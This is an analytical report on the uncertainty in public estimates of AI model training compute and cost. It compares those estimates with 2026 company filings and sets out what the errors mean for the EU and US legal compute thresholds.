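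Two emissions figures are in circulation. Epoch AI multiplied its energy estimate by 0.49 kilograms of CO2 per kilowatt-hour, the intensity of natural gas, and got 154,000 tons, which implies about 314 GWh. AlgeriaTech's *The Stanford Number That Reframes the AI Debate* gives 72,816 tons, less than half as much. Stating it to five digits doesn't make it more reliable. Emitting that amount from 314 GWh would require electricity at 0.23 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, much cleaner than gas, so whoever calculated it probably started from a lower energy estimate.

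### Claude

Epoch AI's compute estimates for Anthropic's Claude models come from test scores and remarks about training cost. It imputed 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Claude 3 Opus and 3.6 × 10^25 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For the latter it could also cite Dario Amodei's statement that training had cost "a few $10M's", which is independent of the scores but consistent with a wide range of compute. At $4 an hour, $40 million rents 10 million H100-hours, which yield 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 30 per cent utilisation in a 16-bit format. At $2 an hour, $80 million rents 40 million H100-hours, which yield 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation in an 8-bit format. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and their results differ by a factor of 13.

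Anthropic has been more specific about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The company contacted the writer of the newsletter Interconnects after it published the article *GPT-4.5*. A note added to the article repeats the remark about a few tens of millions of dollars, and says that Anthropic did not consider Claude 3.7 Sonnet a 10^26 FLOP model and expected its later models to be much bigger. This is second-hand, but it is one of the few statements from a leading developer that directly concern a model's FLOP. It is consistent with the top of Epoch AI's range for the model, 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26. Epoch AI's single estimate of 3.4 × 10^25 is close to the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale and has little other basis.

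For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI had neither usable scores nor a remark about cost. It reasoned that Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably took 1 to 4 × 10^25 FLOP, that Claude Sonnet 4 may have been a scaled-up version of it, and that Opus 4 was larger than Sonnet 4. From this it gave a probable range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 and entered 1.5 × 10^26, marked "Speculative". The entry is a derived estimate, several steps removed from anything Anthropic disclosed. Epoch AI added that Opus 4 might be comparable to "next-generation" models such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, but the list's figures for those two differed by a factor of seven and were both later revised by Epoch AI, so the comparison doesn't narrow the range.

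### GPT-5 and the problem of post-training

Until GPT-5, each new GPT model probably took more compute than the one before. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI broke the pattern by focusing on post-training a smaller model. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods of training models to reason made post-training so effective that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and keep the same performance. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that needs $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training with the old methods, but $20 million and $2 million with the new ones.

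Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's use of less compute to a lack of time. Post-training needs many experiments, which take longer on a larger model, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors, especially from Anthropic in coding. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI probably saw it as "a big disaster" that GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Claude model.

The argument is persuasive about the direction but much weaker as a basis for a number, because it relies on reasons OpenAI had and includes no measurement of what OpenAI did. Epoch AI describes the tenfold saving as a rough estimate that is based on limited data and varies with the test. If GPT-5 had used a hundred times GPT-4's compute, as earlier generations would suggest, it would have needed over 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute.

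Estimates of a model's training compute now depend on which phases of training are counted. Epoch AI's database includes pre-training in a model's training compute and records fine-tuning, meaning further training of a finished model, in a separate column. Which column a phase belongs in depends partly on what the developer calls it. The classification hardly mattered when post-training was 1 per cent of the total. For OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that post-training took anywhere from 1 to 30 per cent of the base model's compute. The best disclosed case is DeepSeek's R1, whose additional training took about 5 per cent as many chip-hours as training V3.

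Post-training may account for a far higher share of Grok 4's compute. xAI presented the model's pre-training as equal to Grok 3's, in which case the gap between Epoch AI's two estimates, about 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP, would be mostly post-training. That is over a third of Grok 4's total. The estimate is uncertain because training by trial and error uses chips less efficiently than pre-training does. The model has to generate its attempts one token at a time, and the chips spend more of that time waiting for memory. A forum user guessed that such training might perform a fifth as many operations per hour. At that rate, if xAI gave both phases equal chip time, Grok 4 would have taken twice Grok 3's chip-hours and cost nearly twice as much, but used only 1.2 times the FLOP, or about 3.8 × 10^26.

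Developers often train one model on synthetic data, or text that another model has written, and Epoch AI asks whether the compute for the model that wrote the text should count too. According to Interconnects, OpenAI used GPT-4.5 internally to help train other models. If GPT-5 was one of them and GPT-4.5's training counts in full, GPT-5's compute rises from 6.3 × 10^25 to about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, a sevenfold increase. Counting it in full seems excessive, since several models may have benefited, but there is no agreed way to divide it among them. OpenAI also trained GPT-4.5 itself partly with data derived from smaller models.

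### The models of 2026

Published estimates are even scarcer for the leading models of 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists ten items between 18 September and 3 December 2026, and none of them estimates the training compute of an individual new model. The items on computing cover the capacity and spending of companies or of the whole industry.

The most specific figures come from forum discussions, which put Anthropic's Claude Mythos and an OpenAI model then known by the code name Spud at about 10^27 FLOP. They have no separate estimate for Claude Fable. The calculation starts from electricity. Each company is supposed to have had data centres drawing 1 to 2 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the estimate assigns 300 megawatts to one pre-training run. That would power about 200,000 H100s, or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips with the same combined speed. The estimate then assumes an 8-bit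 number format, a utilisation of 40 per cent and three months of training:

200,000 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP

Nothing in the calculation is specific to Mythos. It describes what a company of that size could do if it chose to, and each choice is open to doubt:

| Change | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| 16-bit format | 6.2 × 10^26 |
| Two months, or four | 8.3 × 10^26, or 1.7 × 10^27 |
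| Utilisation of 30 per cent, or 50 | 9.3 × 10^26, or 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 150 megawatts, or 600 | 6.2 × 10^26, or 2.5 × 10^27 |

Forum participants also calculated what size of model would make good use of 10^27 FLOP. Assuming 120 training tokens per active parameter, they got 1.2 trillion active parameters and perhaps 5 to 10 trillion in total. Since this size is derived from the compute estimate, it can't confirm that estimate. One participant objected that Nvidia's Jensen Huang had shown a "GPT-MoE" with only 2 trillion parameters in a 2026 presentation, and took it for a model of the GPT-5 series. Another thought the slide was left over from GPT-4. They had no way to settle it, and neither did people in 2024, when Huang showed a similar slide.

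This method would give about the same estimate for GPT-6 or Gemini 4, because it uses almost no information about the model. Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably take more compute than GPT-4.5, but did not give a figure.

Compute estimates based on hardware depend on the assumed number format. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in an 8-bit format (FP8) as in the 16-bit format BF16. Two forum estimates for GPT-4.5 both assume 100,000 H100s, three months and 40 per cent utilisation. The earlier one assumes BF16 and gives 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and the later one assumes FP8 and gives 6 × 10^26. The doubling comes from the change of format, not from new evidence about GPT-4.5. Estimates made by multiplying parameters by tokens by six are the same in any format.

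Epoch AI counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. This simple rule is probably the best one for comparing what models learned, as long as 8-bit training works about as well as 16-bit, but it is misleading for comparing cost or energy. OpenAI is thought to have trained GPT-4 on A100 chips, which have no 8-bit floating-point (FP8) mode. A run of 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP has 59 times as many operations as GPT-4's estimated total, but if they are 8-bit operations, the run needs only about as much H100 time as a 16-bit run with half as many.

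Estimates for Grok 5 can draw on statements from Musk. alby13 (2026) reported in April that xAI was training seven models at once at its Colossus 2 data centre, and that pre-training the largest, with 10 trillion parameters, would take about two months. alby13 identifies this model as Grok 5, but participants in an earlier forum discussion expected Grok 5 to have 6 trillion parameters.

The 10 trillion parameters and the two months of training don't determine the compute, even if both figures are right. Calculating compute from the duration also requires the number of chips, which the seven models presumably share. The 10 trillion is the total parameter count, but compute depends on the number of active parameters. If one parameter in eight is active and xAI uses 120 tokens per active parameter, training takes 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. If one in thirty is active and xAI uses 240 tokens per active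 parameter, as the forum estimates assume for that ratio, training takes 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. The same 10-trillion-parameter model could therefore use twice as much compute as Grok 4 or a third as much.

Estimates of a company's total computing capacity can at least set an upper limit on the compute used to train one model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers, including OpenAI. Under the forum estimate's other assumptions, a company with 1 to 2 gigawatts could perform at most 4 to 8 × 10^27 FLOP in three months, and only if it stopped all its research and served no customers. Companies that disclose little don't reveal how much of their capacity they give to one model.

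## Company accounts as a check on cost estimates

Companies that want to sell shares to the public have to publish their accounts, and in 2026 several AI developers did. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in January. Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, filed later in the year. OpenAI's accounts for 2025 reached the press without a filing. Outsiders can now compare the figures that journalists reported for Anthropic in 2025 with the company's own.

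An audited account shows what a company spent in a given period, by category, and an outside auditor has tested the records behind it. The company still chooses the categories, and *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, points out that it is a judgement which items an income statement names and which it folds into a subtotal. Regulators do not vouch for the numbers either. The cover of Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that none has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

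Company accounts don't normally list the cost of an individual model, let alone its training compute. A training run can span two financial years, and it shares chips with experiments and paying customers.

### OpenAI's spending in 2024

The best-known breakdown of a developer's compute spending, Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, predates these filings. Epoch AI put the total at about $7 billion, using press reports of documents that investors had received that September. The reports gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models for users) and $1 billion for research compute. OpenAI amortised the research cost over "multiple years", so the $1 billion was only the part it charged to 2024. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion. Because nobody outside OpenAI knows how it separates research from training, Epoch AI combined the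 two into $5 billion of research and development.

The two-year schedule is a guess. A three-year schedule would raise the estimate of research spending to $3 billion and the total to $7.8 billion. Doubling the charge also assumes that all of it came from money spent in 2024. If part of it came from 2023 spending, OpenAI spent less than $2 billion on research compute in 2024.

Only a minority of the $5 billion went on the final training runs of released models. GPT-4.5's final run would have cost roughly $390 million at about $2.10 per chip-hour, using the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chips and duration, or $1.2 billion using the top of every range. The other models add much less. GPT-4o would have cost about $70 million at Epoch AI's high estimate of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming $2 per H100-hour and 40 per cent utilisation. Even with every model at its high estimate, the final runs come to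 less than $2 billion. The rest paid for experiments, failed runs and models that OpenAI released later or not at all. DeepSeek explicitly left much of this kind of spending out of its $5.6 million figure.

With middle values throughout, OpenAI's research and development compute cost about ten times as much as its final runs. This is compatible with Cottier and colleagues' ratio of between 1.2 and 4 for a single model, because a company also does research that belongs to no particular model. But multiplying the cost of a final run by 4 doesn't give a company's research budget.

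Epoch AI warns that the spending figures include projections for the last quarter of 2024. It found the figures plausible because OpenAI's revenue was about $3.7 billion, which would leave a margin of around 50 per cent after inference costs. This check did not compare the figures with audited spending.

### Testing the figures for Anthropic

In December 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had spent $4.1 billion that year on training its models. It also reported a gross margin of 40 per cent, meaning that 60 per cent of revenue went on the direct costs of providing the service. Epoch AI applied that 60 per cent to projected revenue of $4.5 billion and inferred that serving the models had cost $2.7 billion. Training and serving together come to $6.8 billion of spending on compute.

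Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement that American regulators require before a share sale, on 26 October 2026. Its 2025 spending on "compute and infrastructure" had become public a month earlier, when Reuters saw a confidential draft. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) relays the figure as $7.33 billion, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion.

The public filing supports that figure. According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, the amended S-1 gives 2025 revenue as $4.585 billion, of which $2.545 billion came in the first nine months, and nine-month compute spending as $4.381 billion. That leaves revenue of $2.040 billion for the last quarter. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, reports that revenue in that quarter was 0.69 times compute spending:

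4.381 + 2.040 ÷ 0.69 ≈ $7.34 billion

(Tully also gives the ratio as 67 cents on the dollar, which would make the total $7.43 billion, so 0.69 is probably the correct one.)

The earlier figures compare with the filed ones as follows:

| Anthropic, 2025 | Reported or inferred in 2025 | Filed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $4.585 billion | 2% too low |
| Compute | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7% too low |
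| All other expenses | $2.9 billion | $5.32 billion | 45% too low |
| Total expenses | $9.7 billion | $12.65 billion | 23% too low |

The compute estimate is very good, with an error of 7 per cent, and some of that error may come from differing definitions. "Compute and infrastructure" is a broader category than training plus serving, and could include ordinary cloud services used for neither.

The large error is in the other expenses. Epoch AI estimated total expenses by adding a projected loss of $5.2 billion to revenue. That loss was EBITDA, which excludes depreciation and amortisation, and companies often exclude pay in shares too. Anthropic's filed operating loss was $8.06 billion, so the projection may have been accurate as an EBITDA figure. Epoch AI had called its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative" because second-hand reports seldom make the accounting clear.

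The annual total can't be used to check the split between $4.1 billion for training and $2.7 billion for serving customers, and there is some reason to doubt that split. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of 2026. That is at most 18 cents per dollar of revenue, whereas the $2.7 billion Epoch AI inferred for 2025 implies 60 cents. Serving may well have become much cheaper relative to revenue. But Epoch AI counted every direct cost of providing the service as compute, which would make $2.7 billion too high. If serving also took under a third of the bill in 2025, the rest was at least $4.9 billion, and the reported $4.1 billion for training was at least 16 per cent too low, unless some of the rest was not for training.

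### From $433 million to nearly $10 billion a quarter

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has grown very fast:

| Period | Spending |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.433 billion |
| 2024 | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $7.33 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $8.945 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.863 billion |

*Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, gives the 2023 figure. The 2024 figure is a third of the 2025 one, based on Dina's report that spending tripled. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the figure for the first half of 2026, and Sacra gives the one for the third quarter. The 2025 accounts are audited, but the 2026 figures are not, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

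You calculates growth of about four times a year, compared with three times for OpenAI. However, growth in spending isn't the same as growth in computation. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation that $5.0 billion of the third quarter's compute came under short-term commitments, which cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its long contracts. More than half of that quarter's compute spending therefore bought less computation per dollar than Anthropic normally gets.

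The same filings include a much larger figure that is likely to cause confusion, about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic has signed, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra notes that these are future obligations, some running to 2045, not expenses already incurred. Reuters reported an earlier total of $518 billion with six partners from the draft, and Tully reported $630 billion for seven contracts from the October filing. Anthropic spent $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about 2 per cent of the newest total.

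### The other companies

MiniMax and Z.ai had to publish more detail about compute than Anthropic's single line contains. Epoch AI took these figures from their prospectuses:

| | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research and development compute | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $38 million | $9 million |
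| Staff | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other expenses | $86 million | $48 million |

Z.ai spent about 20 times as much on compute for research and development as on serving its models, and MiniMax spent nearly 4 times as much. OpenAI's ratio in 2024 was 2.8, according to Epoch AI's breakdown. A company with few customers spends little on serving them, so OpenAI's ratio would be a poor guide to a small developer's budget. MiniMax's $142 million is 25 times the published cost of DeepSeek-V3's final run, but that compares a whole company's spending with the cost of one model.

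OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are harder to classify because they are reportedly audited but OpenAI hasn't filed them. The writer Ed Zitron published the figures and the Financial Times verified them, according to capefearadvisors. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, including about $17 billion paid to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* relayed a report that OpenAI's cloud compute bill would exceed $15 billion. The payments to Microsoft are roughly consistent with that, but OpenAI may have paid Microsoft for things other than compute, and may have bought compute elsewhere.

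The same Epoch AI page described $15 billion as around three times OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. That implies about $5 billion for 2024, while the breakdown gives nearly $7 billion. Not doubling the $1 billion research charge would close some of the gap, but a reader who combines the growth rate from one page with the 2024 total from the other could still get a figure that is far too high.

SpaceX's filing includes xAI in its AI segment. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that this segment had a free cash flow loss of $14 billion in 2025. Free cash flow counts money spent on buildings and equipment in the year the company pays for them. Epoch AI's estimate of $490 million for training Grok 4 is 3.5 per cent of that loss. The estimate could be several times too high or too low without visibly conflicting with the accounts.

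According to the filing, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity. At the full rate, that is $3.75 billion a quarter, or 38 per cent of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX, the seller, disclosed the price, which makes it useful evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's books.

In an earlier draft, SpaceX put the cost of building its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt. It removed the figure before publication, for unknown reasons. Morningstar combined the cost figure with the Anthropic contract and concluded that SpaceX could recoup its AI infrastructure spending in under a month.

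That conclusion is almost certainly wrong, because the $2.7 million per megawatt can hardly include the chips. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion. That is $38 million per megawatt, 14 times the draft's figure. Morningstar calculates a payback time of 2.2 months at double the draft's cost, which implies 1.1 months at the draft's own cost and about 15 months at $38 million per megawatt. The draft figure may be accurate for the building and its power supply, but it comes from a deleted line in a leaked draft, so it is weaker evidence than anything SpaceX filed.

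### From dollars to FLOP

The leaked figures for Anthropic's revenue and compute spending were close to those in the later filing. But this is only one company in one year, and the report came out in December, when little of the year was left to predict. The leak and the filing also presumably both came from Anthropic's own books, so their agreement shows that the journalists had seen real numbers and copied them correctly. Most estimates of training compute are based on much less information, so the accuracy of a leaked budget is no reason to trust them.

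Converting the filed spending into computation runs into the same difficulty as Amodei's remark about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If all of Anthropic's $7.33 billion had gone on renting H100s, at Epoch AI's price range of $1.50 to $3 an hour, the same extremes of utilisation and number format would give:

7.33 × 10^9 ÷ 3 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10^27 FLOP

7.33 × 10^9 ÷ 1.5 × 3,600 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP

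Anthropic's dollar figure is known almost exactly, but the estimates of computation derived from it span a range of nearly seven to one, even before allowing for the Google and Amazon chips the company also uses. These estimates cover the whole company over a year. OpenAI's disclosure of its data centres' total power capacity is a better starting point for estimating computation, because the conversion doesn't depend on a price. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* converts that capacity to the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, but this figure also covers every use of the chips.

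A company's accounts can at least set an upper limit on the compute used to train a single model. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and probably did most of the training in 2023, when it spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure. At the price and utilisation estimated for GPT-4's A100s, that money would buy about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. With H100s at $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation, it would buy 3.1 × 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3 Opus, imputed from test scores, is 1.6 × 10^25. That estimate could be seven times too low and still fit within Anthropic's spending for 2023, and no company account could show that it was too high.

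## Effects on legal compute thresholds

Several laws set thresholds for how much computation goes into a single model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce the model's risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A Californian law sets its threshold at 10^26.

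Errors in compute figures can affect laws that use compute thresholds in two ways. Lawmakers who misjudge the compute of existing models may set the threshold too high or too low. Once the threshold is set, someone who misjudges a model's compute may wrongly classify the model as above or below it.

### How the EU chose 10^25

The 10^25 FLOP threshold appeared near the end of the negotiations over the Act. Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges*, dated 7 December 2023, relays a Euractiv report on a compromise document that automatically classed models above the threshold as "systemic". At a press briefing the following Monday, European Commission officials suggested that the threshold was meant to capture the current generation of leading models, according to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*. They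 also said that lawmakers had not considered whether it would apply to any particular model, such as GPT-4 or Gemini.

The European Commission's questions and answers, dated 12 December, are more definite. The German version, *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2023), justifies the threshold by saying that it captures the most advanced models of the time, GPT-4 and "probably" Gemini.

Neither OpenAI nor Google had published a compute figure, and the Commission cited no source. Its officials must have relied on outside estimates, unless the companies had told them something privately. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and the SemiAnalysis leak were both public by then, and both put the model at about twice the threshold. The Commission's wording fits this explanation, since it was sure about GPT-4, for which a figure had circulated since March, and unsure about Gemini, which Google had announced only six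 days earlier. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show who first proposed 10^25 or why.

If the aim was to set the threshold just below GPT-4's training compute, it succeeded only if GPT-4 used at least half the compute estimated for it. If the true figure were a third of the estimate, or 7 × 10^24 FLOP, the threshold would have excluded the one model that the Commission was sure it covered. If the true figure were three times the estimate, the threshold would have been a sixth of the leading model's compute instead of half. Neither error would change anyone's duties now, because Article 51 of the EU AI Act gives the number without reference to any model. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when technical progress makes this necessary.

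The European Commission has since cited outside estimates openly. Its *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* refers to Epoch AI's cost study for the claim that a training run at the threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros. GPT-4's estimated costs, scaled down to that threshold, come to about $19 million amortised or $37 million at rental prices. At DeepSeek-V3's efficiency and assumed price, the same computation would cost about $16 million. "Tens of millions" was therefore fair for a run in 2022 but rather high by 2025.

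The European Commission made its own estimates for a second, lower threshold. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as general-purpose, with lighter duties, if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. An annex supports this threshold with calculations for eight unnamed models, most with one to four billion parameters. The results range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

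For two of the eight models, the Commission estimated compute from published chip-hours and, like outside estimators, guessed the utilisation, which it put at 50 per cent. One of these models, an image generator, comes out just above 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent utilisation, the estimate would have been 6.5 × 10^22. The other, a language model with a billion parameters, comes out at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the rule of six, that much compute would imply about 108 trillion training tokens, three times as many as for any other model in the annex. Probably either its utilisation was far below 50 per cent or the chip-hours included work other than training the model. The error may not have changed the threshold, since five of the six models with token counts also exceed 10^23.

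### The American thresholds of 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The order also covered computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second, a limit on FLOP/s rather than FLOP. A cluster running at that speed would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

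The order did not explain the choice of 10^26. No public estimate put an existing model above that threshold, so the choice depended much less on GPT-4 than the EU's choice did. GPT-4 would have exceeded the threshold only if Epoch AI's estimate had been nearly five times too low.

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Days earlier, the Biden administration had used 10^26 again in its export rules, the AI Diffusion Framework. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) describes the framework as applying this threshold to "controlled models". The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the export rules too.

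The 10^26 threshold remains in state law. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

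New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a similar cost test. A frontier model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, calculated from cloud prices. The bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model (trained on its output) if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that brought it closer to California's law, including one that replaced the spending test with a revenue test.

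Revenue can be measured more reliably than training cost, because it appears in audited accounts, while training cost depends on the definition used. Gemini Ultra's estimated cost was $191 million at rental prices and $30 million amortised, so the method would have determined whether it exceeded a $100 million threshold. New York's bill settled that by prescribing cloud prices, but a developer could still have fallen outside the original bill by changing the number format without reducing the number of operations. On H100s rented at $2 an hour each and running at 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million in a 16-bit format and about $70 million in an 8-bit one.

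Public estimates near 10^26 FLOP are no more reliable than those near 10^25. Epoch AI revised its estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10^25 to about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, which moved it above the American threshold of 10^26. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5, 6.3 × 10^25 FLOP, is below the threshold. If errors are normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-5 exceeds the threshold is 24 per cent with a 90% interval that extends a factor of three in either direction, and 37 per cent with one that extends a factor of ten.

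### What a developer has to count

A developer's duties depend on its own estimate of training compute, not on any of these estimates. Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply* made this point about the EU's rules in December 2023, and the Commission's guidelines confirm it. Before starting a large pre-training run, the developer estimates the total computation the model will take. If the total exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and describing the method. If the total is lower, the developer has to keep monitoring it during and after training.

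In its guidelines, the European Commission describes the same two methods that outsiders use, one based on the model's design and one on the hardware. Developers may use any method as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported estimate, and they must document their assumptions. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

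A margin of 30 per cent is much tighter than the ranges attached to public estimates, which run from 3 to 31 times in either direction. The effect on a yes-or-no question is easiest to see with GPT-4. Suppose that 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is the middle of a log-normal distribution, one in which the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve. A 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either way, so a threefold interval means a standard deviation of ln 3 ÷ 1.645 = 0.67. The threshold lies ln 2.1 = 0.74 below the estimate, or 1.11 standard deviations, and a bell curve has 87 per cent of its area above that point. The same steps give the other rows:

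| Uncertainty of the estimate | Range around 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Chance of exceeding 10^25 | Chance of exceeding 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 1.5 × 10^25 to 2.7 × 10^25 | near certain | near zero |
| 3 times | 7.0 × 10^24 to 6.3 × 10^25 | 87% | 1% |
| 10 times | 2.1 × 10^24 to 2.1 × 10^26 | 70% | 13% |
| 31 times | 6.8 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 | 64% | 23% |

With the widest interval, a model whose estimated compute is twice the threshold is only slightly more likely to be above the threshold than below it. The evidence on GPT-4's hardware supports something near the threefold row.

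Even a developer with perfect records needs to know which computation to include. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* mentions pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission's general rule is to include all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the guidelines give examples:

| Computation | Include it? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and any other training that changes the parameters | Yes |
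| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples later discarded | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights the developer merged into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Training the parent model in a distillation | Not required |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers | Not required |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Not required |
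| Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments | Not required |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not required |

The Commission's rule on synthetic data can make the legal total much larger than a public estimate. In the guidelines' example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100. Generating a token takes about two FLOP per active parameter, and training on one takes about six. If a model of the same size generated all the training data this way, each training token would take 6 FLOP per parameter for training and 20 for generation. The legal total would be 4.3 times an estimate that counts only training. A model that outsiders put at 3 × 10^24 FLOP would then be over the EU threshold. Few developers, if any, generate all their training data this way, but outsiders seldom know how much of it was.

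The EU's distillation rule, by contrast, lowers the total. If OpenAI used GPT-4.5 to write training data for GPT-5, it would have to count the compute used to generate that data but not the compute used to train GPT-4.5. This excludes the largest item in the sevenfold range for GPT-5, which results from counting GPT-4.5's training in full. California's definition doesn't mention synthetic data, so a developer may arrive at different totals for the same model under EU and California law.

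To save memory, a developer may discard intermediate results during the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The legal total excludes these repeated calculations. In the extreme case, the chips repeat the entire forward pass and perform eight FLOP per parameter and token instead of six. A developer who takes utilisation from a meter that counts every operation would then overstate the legal total by a third, slightly more than the permitted margin.

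Misapplying the formula can also put a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The guidelines multiply six by the total number of parameters and the number of tokens, but only for "some dense" models, which use all their parameters for every token. For DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, this formula would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the threshold, whereas counting only the parameters active for each token gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, well below it.

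These rules could decide which side of the EU threshold DeepSeek's larger V4 model falls on, even though DeepSeek has disclosed the main inputs. By the rule of six, the model's active parameters and training tokens give 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 3 per cent below the threshold. Post-training took roughly 5 per cent of the chip-hours for R1. If it added 5 per cent to V4's compute, with the chips working as efficiently as in pre-training, the total would be 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP. The rule of six may also give too low a figure, since DeepSeek's own count for V3 was about an eighth higher than the rule gives. V4 therefore probably exceeds the threshold, but a developer could defend an estimate on either side. With a 30 per cent margin, the same applies to any estimate from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

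Outside estimates can matter more directly for companies that modify someone else's model. According to the European Commission's answers on the guidelines, such a company takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. Without access to OpenAI's records, a company modifying GPT-4 would calculate a limit of 7 × 10^24 FLOP from Epoch AI's estimate, and that limit could be wrong by the same factor as the estimate. Very few modifications come near that size.

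### Counting the models above the line

Public estimates are the main basis for counts of how many models the law might cover. Epoch AI lists 33 models that it believes exceeded the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and found 22 more that were probably below it but could not be ruled out. The list stops in mid-2025. Of the 33 models, 8 have no numerical estimate and 14 have estimates within three times the threshold, including 6 at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP or less.

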